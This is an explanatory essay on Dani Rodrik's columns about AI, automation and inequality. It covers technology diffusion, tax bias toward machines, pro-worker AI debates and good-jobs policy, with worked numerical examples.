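# Dani Rodrik's Project Syndicate columns on artificial intelligence, work and inequality

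## What are these columns, and why does Rodrik doubt that innovation alone makes a society richer?

Dani Rodrik is a Turkish economist, born in Istanbul in 1957, who holds a chair in international political economy at Harvard's Kennedy School. Much of his research is on economic development and globalization, including why some poor countries grow while others stall and how trade affects the societies that open up to it. He also writes a monthly column for Project Syndicate, a non-profit that distributes commentary by economists, politicians and other public figures to newspapers around the world. According to his August 2026 résumé (Rodrik, 2026), he is a former president of the International Economic Association and joined the Partnership on AI's steering committee on AI, labor and the economy that year. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics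 and civil-society groups.

Rodrik occasionally writes about AI in his column. His own list, *Commentary*, has fourteen Project Syndicate pieces from June 2025 to August 2026, one with AI in its title. Most of the others deal with trade, China, Europe, democracy and American politics. The Jamaica Gleaner newspaper's selection, *Stories by Dani Rodrik for Project Syndicate*, also leans toward China's trade surplus and Donald Trump's tariffs.

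Rodrik's columns on automation and AI begin with *From Welfare State to Innovation State* (January 2015), which is about sharing the profits of new technology. *Innovation Is Not Enough* (June 9, 2016) and *Technology for All* (March 2020) followed, and a 2023 column applied the 2016 argument to language models. The two columns from 2026 are *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (April 13) and *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, which the online magazine Social Europe ran on November 13.

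Outlets that republish the columns often change their titles. The World Economic Forum reprinted the 2016 column as *Why innovation alone isn't enough to boost economies*. The Croatian business daily Poslovni dnevnik called the April 2026 column *Pitanje nije što će AI učiniti nama* ("The question is not what AI will do to us"), a phrase from Rodrik's closing sentence.

### The terms

Productivity is the value of what a worker produces in a given time. For a whole economy, it sets a rough ceiling on average income, because a country's people together cannot consume much more than they produce unless someone abroad lends or gives them the difference.

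Technologies that raise productivity can affect workers very differently. Labor-replacing technology does tasks that workers used to do, as when a self-checkout till takes over part of a cashier's job. Labor-complementing technology lets workers do more tasks, or more demanding ones. For example, a diagnostic tool can allow a nurse to treat conditions that used to need a doctor. The same product can do both. A spreadsheet program makes a financial analyst more useful and a bookkeeping clerk less so. Economists call that kind of change skill-biased because it raises demand for highly skilled workers relative to everyone else.

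Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the firms that first use it to the rest of the economy. When it stalls, the result can be productive dualism, a lasting gap between a few highly productive firms or sectors and all the others. (In 2016 Rodrik wrote of "technological dualism".) The gap matters for what he calls good jobs, which pay enough for a middle-class life and offer security, some autonomy and prospects. A firm that produces little per worker cannot pay well for long, so an economy with a small productive core will tend to have few good jobs, however productive that core is.

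### Where new technology gets stuck

Rodrik opens the 2016 column with a dispute among three groups about technology. Techno-optimists expect living standards to rise faster than ever. Techno-pessimists point to disappointing productivity statistics and expect the benefits to stay limited. A third group, whom he tentatively calls "techno-worriers", agrees with the optimists about how large the changes are but fears for jobs and equality. Rodrik argues that the groups agree on the pace of innovation, which he considers plainly fast. They disagree about whether the innovations will stay confined to a few technology-intensive sectors, which employ the most skilled professionals and make up a small part of GDP, or spread to the bulk of the economy.

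The first obstacle to diffusion he considers is demand. Consumers in rich countries spend most of their income on services such as health, education, transport and housing, and on retail goods. He wrote in 2016 that technology had so far changed comparatively little in many of these sectors. His figures come from *Digital America*, a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. Since 2005, US productivity had grown fastest in information and communications technology and in media, which together made up less than 10% of GDP. Government services and health care produced more than a quarter of GDP and had virtually no productivity growth.

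The shares matter because a sector's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. Suppose a sector with 10% of GDP raises its productivity by 5% in a year. That would add about half a percentage point to national productivity growth. Health care and government, with 25% of GDP, would add as much by improving only 2%. Fast-improving sectors also tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Their products get cheaper, and unless customers buy much more of them, a growing share of spending goes to sectors where productivity hasn't improved.

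Optimists, including McKinsey's analysts, see an opportunity in the same numbers because the lagging sectors have so much left to gain. Pessimists think the gap may be a lasting feature of modern economies. Rodrik cites the economic historian Robert Gordon, who argues that electricity, the automobile, the airplane, air conditioning and household appliances changed ordinary life in every sector, to an extent that digital technology may never match. The McKinsey figures cannot settle this because they cover only about a decade, already past. In such data, a sector that has not yet adopted a technology looks the same as one that never will. Government productivity also looks flat partly because public services have no market price, so statisticians have commonly valued them at what they cost to provide. By that method, a better-run office barely registers as more productive. Still, it is hard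 to dispute that hospitals, schools and public offices provide a large part of what people in rich countries consume, and a technology that does nothing for them leaves that part out.

On the supply side, Rodrik asks whether the innovating sector can get the capital and skills it needs to keep expanding. In advanced economies it usually can, but if the technology is skill-biased, its spread widens the earnings gap between high-skill and low-skill workers, and growth comes with rising inequality, as it did in the 1990s. Diffusion alone would therefore not satisfy the worriers, because a technology can reach every sector and still benefit people who were already well paid the most.

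### The missing escalator

Developing countries have the harder supply problem, because most of their workers have few formal skills. For a long time this did not hold them back. Garment making and car assembly needed many workers but little schooling, so a country could turn peasants into factory workers "virtually overnight", as Rodrik puts it. They produced far more than before, and incomes rose. Once robots do the assembly and the remaining jobs require training, a large low-skilled workforce is no longer an advantage, and factories have less reason to locate where wages are low.

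Rodrik connects this to "premature deindustrialization", the subject of a paper he had published shortly before. Industry's share of jobs and output normally rises as a country gets richer, peaks, and then declines as services take over. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik 2015) found that this share now peaks at a lower level, and that countries reach the peak sooner and at much lower incomes than the early industrializers did.

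The paper also reports that Asian countries and exporters of manufactures have largely escaped the trend, unlike Latin America, which complicates the column's short version. Asian factories can buy the same robots as anyone else, so machines are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The pattern suggests that competition from successful exporters helped shrink industry elsewhere. Automation and trade have different implications for AI as explanations. If robots caused the decline, it should continue as automation improves, but if trade did, much depends on which countries export what.

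The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested a more hopeful path, in which poor countries may not need to industrialize as richer countries did because innovation trickles down to them as new, cheap products. Cowen calls this "cellphones instead of automobile factories". Rodrik asks what these countries will produce and export, apart from primary products such as crops and minerals, to pay for the phones.

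The gain Cowen describes is real. If the price of a phone halves, a coffee-growing country can buy twice as many phones with the same amount of coffee, and people can use phones to earn money as well as for enjoyment. But the gain on the purchase is limited by how much people already spend on such goods, and, as Rodrik rightly objects, it does not by itself give a farm laborer more productive work. In 2016 he offered no alternative, writing that it was unclear whether anything could effectively substitute for industrialization. By May 2026, in his column *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, he placed the best hope of developing economies in more productive services that employ many people, according to the summary on Social Europe's *Dani Rodrik* page. This proposal addresses work better than exports, since shops, restaurants and care homes sell mainly to people nearby.

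### How the average can fall while the best firms improve

In the 2016 column, Rodrik notes that productivity across Latin America's economies had stagnated even though the region's best-managed firms and most advanced sectors had innovated a good deal. He argues that workers were moving from more productive activities to less productive ones, which undid the gains made inside the leading firms. He and his co-authors call this "growth-reducing structural change". Margaret McMillan co-wrote several of the papers on structural change listed in Rodrik's résumé.

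In an invented example, an economy has 100 workers. Half work in a leading sector and produce 100 each, and half work in a lagging sector and produce 20 each, so the average is 60. Innovation then raises output per worker in the leading sector to 130, but the sector keeps only 30 of its 50 workers. The other 20 move to the lagging sector, where they produce 20 each. Total output is now 30 × 130 plus 70 × 20, or 5,300, and the average has fallen to 53. The table compares this outcome with two alternatives.

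| Invented case | Output per worker, leading sector | Share of workers in leading sector | Average for the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 60 |
| Innovation, nobody moves | 130 | 50% | 75 |
| Innovation, leading sector sheds workers | 130 | 30% | 53 |
| No innovation, leading sector hires | 100 | 60% | 68 |

Economists split such a change into two parts:

change in average = sum of (old employment share × change in productivity) + sum of (new productivity × change in employment share)

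The first part is the gain innovation would have produced if everyone had stayed put, which is 0.5 × 30, or 15. The second is the effect of a fifth of the workforce moving from jobs that now yield 130 to jobs that yield 20, a loss of 0.2 × 110, or 22. The net result is a loss of 7. To keep the average at 60, the leading sector would have had to keep a little over 36% of the workers. The last row illustrates a point Rodrik makes in passing, that productivity can sometimes grow without any innovation if people move to where they produce more.

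The outcome in this example is worse than automation alone would produce, because the leading sector loses sales as well as workers. Its total output drops from 5,000 to 3,900. If it had kept selling 5,000 with fewer people, it would employ about 38, the rest would work in the lagging sector, and the average would be about 62. The economy would have missed most of the potential gain of 15 from labor-replacing technology, but it would not have become poorer. For the average to fall, something else has to happen too, such as imports taking the leading sector's customers, or the workforce growing and the newcomers finding jobs only in the lagging sector.

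The Latin American case supports the claim that innovation in the best firms need not raise a country's productivity. It does not show that innovation caused the stagnation, and Rodrik does not quite say that it did. He says the result depends on a severe gap between sectors and on productive activities that "do not expand rapidly enough". He also says there is evidence of the same movement of workers in the United States, but gives no figures. Structural change can reduce growth there without lowering average productivity, as long as the loss from workers changing sectors is smaller than the gain within the leading sectors.

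Rodrik therefore concludes that living standards depend on productivity across the whole economy, and that innovation matters to the extent that it raises that productivity. He credits the pessimists with recognizing this. He allows that the optimists might still be right, but to make their case they would have to trace a technology's effects beyond the sector that invented it to the economy as a whole.

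## Can innovation be directed toward work that ordinary people can do?

In the 2016 column, Rodrik took new technologies as given and asked how far they would spread. By 2020 he was asking why companies and governments develop some technologies and neglect others. *Technology for All*, which the Jordan Times reprinted in March 2020, begins with the gap between the skills of the average worker and the skills that frontier technologies demand. Rodrik calls the usual remedy of more education and retraining "oddly one-sided", because innovators can also design technology for the skills that workers already have.

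Some of the tools Rodrik has in mind would let people do work that used to need more training, such as AI systems that help nurses carry out physicians' procedures or craftsmen take on engineers' tasks. Others would let people offer a more specialized service in their current jobs, such as software that helps a teacher adapt lessons to each student. His argument depends on whether public policy can influence the decision to build such tools.

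### Who decides what gets invented

Rodrik's first answer is that governments influence the direction of innovation all the time, through research grants, patent rules, loan guarantees and tax breaks. His main example is the driverless car. In the 2000s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held competitions for autonomous vehicles in the hope of reducing battlefield casualties. DARPA credits these competitions with creating the research community behind today's driverless cars. Rodrik suggests that an agency more concerned about jobs might have pushed for different technologies. The example shows that a government can speed up a technology it wants, but also that the results can stray far from the original purpose, since contests meant to protect soldiers helped produce a machine that can replace taxi drivers.

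Private companies do most of the research, however. According to Rodrik's *Democratising Innovation* (August 2020), businesses account for 72% of research and development spending in the United States, and in other rich countries their share ranges from 60% in Singapore to 78% in South Korea. Businesses rely on publicly funded science, publicly trained scientists, patents and tax credits, yet governments give little attention to the kind of technology they develop.

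Much of the choice falls to venture capitalists, who finance young companies in return for shares. Rodrik takes his figures on them from Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda. The top 5% of US venture investors raise half of the capital, and the San Francisco, New York and Boston areas make up about two-thirds of the industry. Of the partners at top firms who sit on at least one company board, three-quarters attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford. Rodrik thinks it would be surprising if the investors' similar backgrounds did not affect what they fund. That is plausible, but these figures don't measure what they fund, and a more varied group might still favor products that cut customers' wage bills.

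Rodrik also thinks that a fixation with automation misleads even smart investors. In 2016 Elon Musk announced that a fully automated factory would build Tesla's Model 3. Two years later production was far behind its targets, and Musk had to set up a new assembly line staffed by people. "Humans are underrated," Musk conceded. Tesla corrected this mistake without government help, so the case is weak evidence that governments should steer innovation. Markets are less likely to correct automation that works just well enough to be profitable.

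Rodrik wrote in August 2020 that no government had a program devoted specifically to labor-friendly technology. Among existing public programs, DARPA serves the military, and its clean-energy counterpart, ARPA-E, had barely a tenth of DARPA's budget that year.

Power also affects how a technology is used once it exists. Physicians can keep less-credentialed staff away from advanced tasks, so a nurse who could perform a procedure with a new tool may still not be legally allowed to. Similar software can let managers track every movement in a warehouse or give workers more control over their day. In his March 2020 column, Rodrik says it is easy to guess which use is more common, but he offers no data.

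### How taxes can favor the machine

Rodrik's most specific example of a hidden push toward automation is the tax system. He cites Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and co-winner of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, who argues that firms get a tax benefit for buying robots but none for adding good jobs.

In a hypothetical example, a worker costs a firm $50,000 a year, made up of a $40,000 wage and $10,000 in tax. A machine that does the same work costs $45,000 a year and is untaxed, so the firm buys it and saves $5,000. If the wage reflects what the worker could produce elsewhere, the economy has used $45,000 of resources to free $40,000 of labor. It is $5,000 poorer because the government's $10,000 loss in tax revenue exceeds the firm's $5,000 gain.

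More generally, the firm automates when

m < w(1 + t)

where m is the cost of the machine, w the wage and t the tax rate on labor. The economy gains only when m < v, where v is what the displaced worker goes on to produce. When m lies between v and w(1 + t), automation is profitable for the firm and wasteful for everyone together.

| What the worker produces elsewhere (v) | Firm's saving from a $45,000 machine | Gain or loss for the economy |
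|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $5,000 | −$20,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | +$5,000 |

The last row matters because other employers pay the same taxes. If one of them would spend $50,000 on this worker, the worker presumably produces about that much there, and the machine is a good use of resources. The tax causes harm when displaced workers end up unemployed, stop looking for work or move to much less productive jobs. Many of the workers in Rodrik's account of Latin America would belong in the first row.

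In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated the gap between US taxes on labor and on equipment and software. They put the effective tax rate on labor between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, which let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. That provision began to phase out in 2023, but Congress made it permanent in July 2025, which should bring the rate on equipment back close to 5%. The 2025 law also gave workers temporary income tax deductions for tips and overtime, but didn't change payroll tax rates.

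By these estimates, Rodrik overstates the average case when he says that "machines are subsidised", though a firm that borrows to buy equipment can also deduct the interest, which may push the tax rate on that equipment below zero. Firms already deduct wages immediately, so a first-year write-off mostly gives machines the same treatment. Much of the remaining gap comes from payroll and income taxes on pay. Many economists also defend light taxes on investment, because new equipment can raise the output and pay of the people who use it. A tax gap is therefore a reason to suspect too much automation, but the size of the excess depends on what happens to the workers.

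### So-so technology

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that displaces workers but barely raises productivity. In the example, a $49,000 machine would replace the $50,000 worker just as a $10,000 machine would, but it would save only $1,000 instead of $40,000. A $40,000 saving can lower prices or raise profits and so create demand for workers elsewhere. With a saving of only $1,000, the worker loses a job and almost nobody gains.

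Acemoglu (2022) presented estimates to the International Economic Association showing that automation displaced labor much faster from 1987 to 2017 than in the previous four decades, while new tasks for people appeared much more slowly. He called the evidence that a lot of this automation was excessive "circumstantial".

The broader record is compatible with that. *An Inclusive Future?* (2022), a Brookings Institution report by Autor, Basu and colleagues, describes rising inequality alongside weak productivity growth in the United States. The top tenth's share of income rose from 34% in the early 1980s to 46%, and productivity growth in the last decade or so averaged less than half its rate before the slowdown of the early 2000s. The report also cites research suggesting that automation may explain 50–70% of the rise in US earnings inequality between 1980 and 2016. So-so technology would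 produce both rising inequality and weak productivity growth, but so would good technology that stays inside a few leading firms, which was Rodrik's worry in 2016.

### From one idea to a program

By December 2021, Rodrik had made the direction of innovation part of a wider plan for good jobs. Project Syndicate summarizes his commentary *A Better Deal for the World's Workers* in its collection *Double Trouble for Workers*, and Diplomatic Courier reprinted it. In the commentary, Rodrik reviews several ways to help workers and finds a limit to each. Some companies profit from treating employees well, but many profit from paying them little. He considers stronger unions indispensable in the United States, but in France strong protections have coincided with high youth unemployment. Expansionary budgets tighten the labor market, but they risk inflation and cannot target the regions or low-skilled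 workers most in need.

He therefore wants governments to increase the supply of middle-skill jobs directly, by redirecting business incentives to firms likely to create them and by rethinking innovation policy. *Fixing capitalism's good jobs problem*, by Rodrik and the Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva, makes labor-friendly innovation one part of a program that also includes employer-linked training, regional policy, and trade rules that protect domestic labor standards.

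*Reviving Appropriate Technology* (February 2022) applies the idea to developing countries. Its title refers to a debate that followed E.F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), which urged poor countries to use simpler, less capital-intensive methods. East Asia's success seemed to prove Schumacher wrong, because modern factories in South Korea, Taiwan and China absorbed millions of rural workers. Rodrik reopens the debate because manufacturing now needs more skill and fewer workers.

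Poor countries have little choice of production methods. The economist Eric Verhoogen notes that higher-quality products usually need more machinery and skill, so suppliers cannot switch to labor-intensive methods and still satisfy multinational customers. *Poor Countries' Technology Dilemma*, a Rodrik column in Ghana's Business & Financial Times, describes the resulting dilemma for African manufacturers, which can become more competitive or create more jobs but find it very hard to do both. Resisting foreign technology can also reduce employment. Gustavo de Souza found that when Brazil taxed the leasing of technology from abroad, affected firms employed a smaller share of skilled workers but also fewer workers overall.

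Rodrik concludes that changing what rich countries invent would be more promising. He concedes that rich countries may not do this for the sake of poorer ones, but argues that they need good jobs too. As evidence that innovation responds to incentives, he cites US research on renewable energy, which grew once government programs and social pressure made it worthwhile. In his February 2023 column, *The Knowledge Mismatch*, reprinted by Diplomatic Courier, he also cites an example from the work of Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry. Thousands of biotech patents target a corn pest common in North America and Europe, while only five unique patents protect against the maize stalk borer, which mainly affects sub-Saharan Africa. Moscona and Sastry estimate that such mismatches account for 15% of the global disparity in agricultural productivity.

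These cases show that money and need can redirect research, but directing it toward jobs is harder in one respect. A seed company can test whether a plant resists the stalk borer, and an energy agency knows that a solar panel burns no coal. It is much harder to tell whether a new tool will raise or lower the demand for workers before people start using it.

### Can officials tell in advance?

That difficulty was central to a 2026 dispute in which Acemoglu, not Rodrik, was the target. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had argued in their book *Power and Progress* that societies should redirect technology toward complementing workers, much as Rodrik does. In July 2026 Acemoglu signed an economists' statement calling for action to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans".

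In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Noah Smith (2026) replied that steering innovation is basically impossible, because inventors do not know how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt could not have predicted most applications of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay then boomed. Smith expects that a panel of experts would hand out rewards and punishments "essentially at random".

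Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, attributes the problem to the economy rather than to the inventor's lack of foresight. A tool's effect on employment depends on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. Suppose a tool halves the labor needed per unit in an industry with 100 workers. If lower prices triple sales, the industry needs 150 workers. If sales rise by only a fifth, it needs 60. The tool is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell whether it replaces or complements labor by examining it alone.

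In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, raises a difficulty that applies to Rodrik's nurses. He examines the five types of technology that Acemoglu, David Autor and Johnson distinguish in a February 2026 paper. Only technologies that create new tasks count as unambiguously good for workers, as MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* also reports. A tool that lets nurses do physicians' work belongs to a more ambiguous type, "expertise-leveling" technology. It may raise nurses' pay, but it makes physicians' expertise less scarce, so physicians may earn less. Gans observes that universal schooling also made the skills of the literate few less scarce, and that nobody calls schooling anti-worker.

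Rodrik can accept that physicians may lose, because he wants better work for people without scarce credentials and already treats physicians' control over advanced tasks as an obstacle. He has more trouble with Tadepalli's point, because a clinic could use the same tool to treat more patients or to employ fewer staff. Still, officials know a little more than Smith suggests. Where many people go without treatment they want, cheaper care is likely to bring more patients if they or their insurers can pay. Sales have less room to grow when most households already buy enough of a product. Such judgments will sometimes be wrong, but so are the judgments behind many grants for medicine and energy.

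The proposals also differ in how much foresight they need. Taxing labor and equipment more equally requires no forecast about particular inventions. Funding a trial of an AI tool in public clinics requires a guess, but officials can check it against the results for patients and staff before they pay for more. Discouraging whole lines of AI research would require knowledge that Smith says nobody has. Rodrik does not clearly separate these approaches in his columns, and his suggestion that regulation might account for a technology's effect on jobs is closest to discouraging whole lines of research.

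### Is there a program, and who would run it?

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with Acemoglu's agenda. On August 17, 2026, The Economist called him "oddly unconvincing" in a headline. According to Ibrahim Ozturk in *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, the magazine treated pro-worker AI as attractive but self-evident and asked who the "we" that should steer AI would be. The American socialist magazine Jacobin defended him in *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), but called his proposals "all too vague".

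The charge of vagueness fits the July statement, which names no policy, better than it fits Acemoglu's other work. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement, investment in health care and education, and legal protection for workers' expertise. Acemoglu's July 2026 essay, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated in October, calls for equal tax rates on labor and capital, subsidized demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and markets that pay experts for high-quality data. He also wrote, as the Indian news agency IANS reported (2026), that the most important tool is "not a silver bullet policy" but a change of perspective, which may explain why some readers found no policy program.

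Gans objects that a list is not enough. Anyone arguing for steering AI should identify what the market fails to price, just as economists decided that fossil fuels were a problem because their price left out the cost of pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues name misaligned incentives among firms and developers, path dependence and an ideology that favors automation. The tax gap is easier to measure than any of these, which also makes it the best-supported part of Rodrik's case.

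Ozturk responds to The Economist's discussion of who should steer innovation by saying that executives, investors and platform owners already do. "The absence of democratic governance is not neutrality," he writes. Rodrik made much the same point in 2020 with his figures on venture capital. This shows that leaving innovation undirected is not an option, but not that a ministry would choose better than investors, who at least lose their own money when they are wrong.

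In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (October 2026), Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions, and not just experts, should decide the direction of something as important as AI. Elsewhere in the exchange, Gans criticizes Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, which is a safety measure and not a jobs policy. He argues that it would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few, and that people can deal with many harms after they appear. Fixing harms afterward works best when they are reversible. Someone who loses a trade at 50 may not find another that pays as well, so the case for acting early is stronger for jobs.

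### Would rival countries automate anyway?

Gans is more sympathetic to Acemoglu's argument that businesses have a choice about technology, although they often claim that competition leaves them none. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he accepts their observation that countries where labor has more power have made different choices about technology and still have globally competitive firms, and he calls it a compelling case against inevitability. The comparison cannot show how much choice countries have, however, and the Brazilian program suggests that a country that depends on foreign technology has less than one that invents its own.

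How the government removes the machine's tax advantage also matters. In the invented tax example, suppose a foreign rival can use the machine for $45,000. If the home government taxes the machine at the same 25% as labor, the machine costs $56,250, so the firm keeps the worker at $50,000, which is $5,000 more than its rival spends. If the government instead removes the tax on the worker, the firm keeps the worker at $40,000 and spends $5,000 less than its rival. The government then has to replace $10,000 in lost revenue, and it could do so with a tax on consumption or land, which would not make the machine cheaper than the worker again.

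Many of Rodrik's preferred examples, such as hospitals and most schools, face little foreign competition, while export factories face far more. A hospital in Ohio does not lose patients because one in Shenzhen has automated its wards. The services that Rodrik recommends to poorer countries in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic* are also mostly local, so a government could try labor-friendly technology in those services without waiting for other governments to agree.

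## Why does Rodrik think income transfers are not enough?

A government that doubts it can steer innovation could leave inventors alone and share the proceeds afterward. Rodrik came close to recommending this in his first column on the subject, *From Welfare State to Innovation State* (2015). He warned that new technologies would push most workers into joblessness or low wages while the owners of the machines took most of the gains, and he proposed making the public one of those owners.

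### A dividend from new technology

Under this proposal, a government would set up several venture funds and hire professionals to run them. The funds would issue bonds and use the money to buy shares in a wide range of new technologies, since only a few new ideas succeed commercially. Managers would follow market principles and work independently of day-to-day politics, as central bankers do, but they would answer to political authorities, especially when returns fell below a set threshold. Citizens would receive the profits as a "social innovation" dividend.

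Rodrik drew on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who had pointed out that US government programs helped create the internet and many of the technologies in the iPhone. The government typically took no stake in the resulting products, so private investors kept the profits. Rodrik also thought that the welfare state needed high taxes but did not stimulate enough investment in innovation to make up for them. Public venture funds would supply that investment and share its rewards.

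The dividend resembles a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. BIEN, an international network that promotes discussion of basic income, publicized the column and called the dividend "a kind of basic income". It differs mainly in its funding. Most basic income plans rely on taxes, and the government sets the amount, while Rodrik's dividend would rise and fall with the funds' profits. He presented it as a supplement to wages that would also let people work shorter hours.

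The funds could pay out far less than a basic income would. Suppose a country with 250 million adults borrows $1 trillion at 4% to buy shares that earn 7%. After interest, the funds have $30 billion a year to pay out, or $120 per adult. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost $3 trillion a year, so the funds would need to be a hundred times larger to cover it. Taxpayers would also bear the risk. If the shares earned only 2%, the funds would lose $20 billion a year, and the government would have to cover the loss.

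### From dividends to jobs

By February 2019 Rodrik was writing about jobs instead of dividends. In *The good jobs challenge*, he argued that there are only three ways to close the gap between the skills employers demand and the skills most workers have. Governments can train workers, but this takes years and technology may advance faster than schools. They can encourage successful firms to hire more low-skilled people, partly by changing which technologies they subsidize. Or they can promote activities that need many workers and little schooling, such as tourism, new kinds of farming, and public employment in construction and services. Rodrik admits that these activities will not be among the most productive, but they may offer much better jobs than informal work. Cash payments are not on the list because they change neither the jobs nor the workers' skills.

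Rodrik addressed basic income by name that May in *An industrial policy for good jobs*, a column he wrote with Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School. They group it with education and social wealth funds, which invest on the public's behalf. All of these increase what people bring to the economy, they write, "without ensuring that better endowments will be put to productive use". The venture funds Rodrik proposed in 2015 were a kind of social wealth fund, so the criticism applies to them too, though the column does not mention them. Rodrik and Sabel still say that "we need many of these policies", but expect them to work best alongside measures that expand productive employment, and perhaps to work only that way in the long run.

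Basic income supporters could reply that cash does affect production. Someone with a guaranteed $1,000 a month can turn down a bad job, and the employer may have to improve it. This is most likely where the employer can afford to pay more. A firm that produces very little per worker may close instead, leaving its former employees with the cash but still no good job. A government could pay a basic income and also help people find work. *Some thoughts on UBI, jobs, and dignity* (2017), a post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, makes this point but notes that the two policies compete for money and political attention.

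Rodrik added a political argument in December 2019, in a column that the World Economic Forum reprinted as *In the age of inequality, there is a need for sensible solutions*. He wanted governments to expand cash grants to poor families, especially in the United States. But he argued that neither these grants nor higher taxes on the rich would help people in the middle, who had lost secure jobs and felt they had lost status too. As evidence, he pointed out that income inequality had not risen much in France before the "yellow vest" protests, and had fallen for two decades in Chile before the unrest there.

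These cases show that measures of income inequality predict discontent poorly, but they are weaker evidence that jobs are the cause. The French protests began over a fuel tax and the Chilean ones over metro fares in Santiago, so both started with complaints about the cost of living. People with insecure jobs may find higher prices harder to absorb, but income transfers would help with that.

### The policy list

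Rodrik's *Comments at New Paradigm conference* (2021) include a matrix that shows where he thinks existing policy falls short. The columns divide policies by whether they act before, during or after production, and the rows by the part of the income distribution they are meant to change.

| | Before production | During production | After production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Health, education, universal basic income | Minimum wage, job guarantee | Transfers, full-employment budget and monetary policy |
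| Middle | Public spending on higher education | Labor laws, industrial and innovation policies | Safety nets, social protection |
| Top | Inheritance taxes | Competition policy | Wealth taxes |

According to Rodrik and Stantcheva, the traditional welfare state mostly educates people before they start work and insures them against misfortunes such as illness or unemployment. This approach depends on good jobs being available to anyone with enough schooling, so it fails when technology and globalization make those jobs permanently scarce. "The welfare state is no longer the answer," Rodrik told the Financial Times journalist Martin Sandbu in *We are in a chronic state of shortage of good jobs* (2021). He therefore concentrates on what he calls productivist policies, which change what firms produce and how.

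The most thoroughly tested of these is training designed with employers. Project Quest in San Antonio, for example, teaches skills for particular occupations, places people in jobs and keeps supporting them afterward. Rodrik and Stantcheva report that randomized trials of such programs found large and lasting gains for participants, though the programs remain small. Because these trials compare people who got the training with people who did not, they can miss cases where a participant takes a job that someone else would have had. Rodrik and Stantcheva therefore want governments to increase the number of good jobs as well.

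To do that, they would replace many business tax breaks with services that particular firms need, such as infrastructure or help with technology. In return, firms would make provisional commitments about how many jobs they will create at different levels. A British program that paid up to 35% of the cost of investments in depressed areas did raise employment at smaller firms, even though it subsidized equipment rather than jobs. The remaining proposals are a "prospective employment test" for publicly funded research and a trade rule against "social dumping". Under the trade rule, after a public investigation, a country could restrict imports made by violating workers' rights, but low wages abroad would not be reason enough.

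*On Productivism* (2023), an essay that draws heavily on the columns, gives the economic justification and offers an answer to Gans, who wanted advocates of steering AI to identify what the market fails to price. Rodrik argues that a firm's decision to automate or move abroad can lead to crime, addiction and broken families in the surrounding community, and that the firm pays for none of this. Economists call such a cost an externality. A transfer can replace a laid-off worker's income without doing anything for the neighbors. But Rodrik doesn't estimate the cost per lost job, which a government would need to know to decide how much to subsidize a good job.

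### Consumers and workers

In his June 2025 column *Abundance for Workers*, Rodrik discusses *Abundance*, a book in which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that well-meaning rules prevent the United States from building enough housing, transport and clean energy. He agrees with them that broad prosperity comes from producing more, but objects to treating consumption as the only purpose of production. He considers the shortage of good jobs for people without college degrees the most glaring failure of rich economies.

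He developed this objection in *Consumers or Workers First?* (2026), a March column that also appeared as Social Europe's *Beyond Affordability*. Rodrik argues that people are producers as well as consumers, and that they get community, dignity and identity from their jobs. Economists since Adam Smith, by contrast, have judged an economy by what people can consume, and US Democrats now do much the same when they campaign on "affordability". He says that losing a job reduces well-being by several times as much as the lost income would explain. In a podcast that StationLM summarizes, he suggested that the loss might be equivalent to "five or six times" the lost earnings. He also traces much of today's polarization and authoritarian populism to regions where decent jobs disappeared for good.

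Rodrik made a similar point about trade on Capitalisn't, a University of Chicago podcast. He said that Americans who lost their jobs to imports did not want only compensation: "They wanted jobs." But he also said that governments had not managed to compensate them. The American experience with trade is therefore a poor test of how people would have reacted to full compensation.

His main example in the March 2026 column is long-term care, which employs several times as many Americans as the car industry. Rodrik would start by improving the jobs, which should attract more workers and so increase the supply of care. Discussions of the sector usually start instead from the shortage of workers and how to provide enough cheap care. He suggests that small teams with more authority over their own work could reduce staff turnover and hospital costs, which could pay for part of the improvements.

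A rough calculation shows why care companies might not do this unprompted. Raising an aide's pay by $2 an hour costs about $4,000 a year. If half of all aides leave every year and each replacement costs $4,000, halving turnover saves $1,000 per job. Suppose better care also prevents one $15,000 hospital stay a year for every five aides, which saves another $3,000 per job. Together, these savings cover the raise, but the hospital savings go to the patients' insurers, leaving the care company $3,000 short per job. A public insurer could pass its savings on to the company. If the savings were smaller, families or taxpayers would have to pay for the better jobs.

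Rodrik accepts that the interests of consumers and workers sometimes conflict. Importing Chinese solar panels is the cheapest way to expand clean energy, but it creates fewer jobs at home than making some of the equipment there. Safety rules have slowed home building in the United States, but they have greatly reduced deaths and injuries among construction workers. In such cases he would give up some efficiency for better and safer work.

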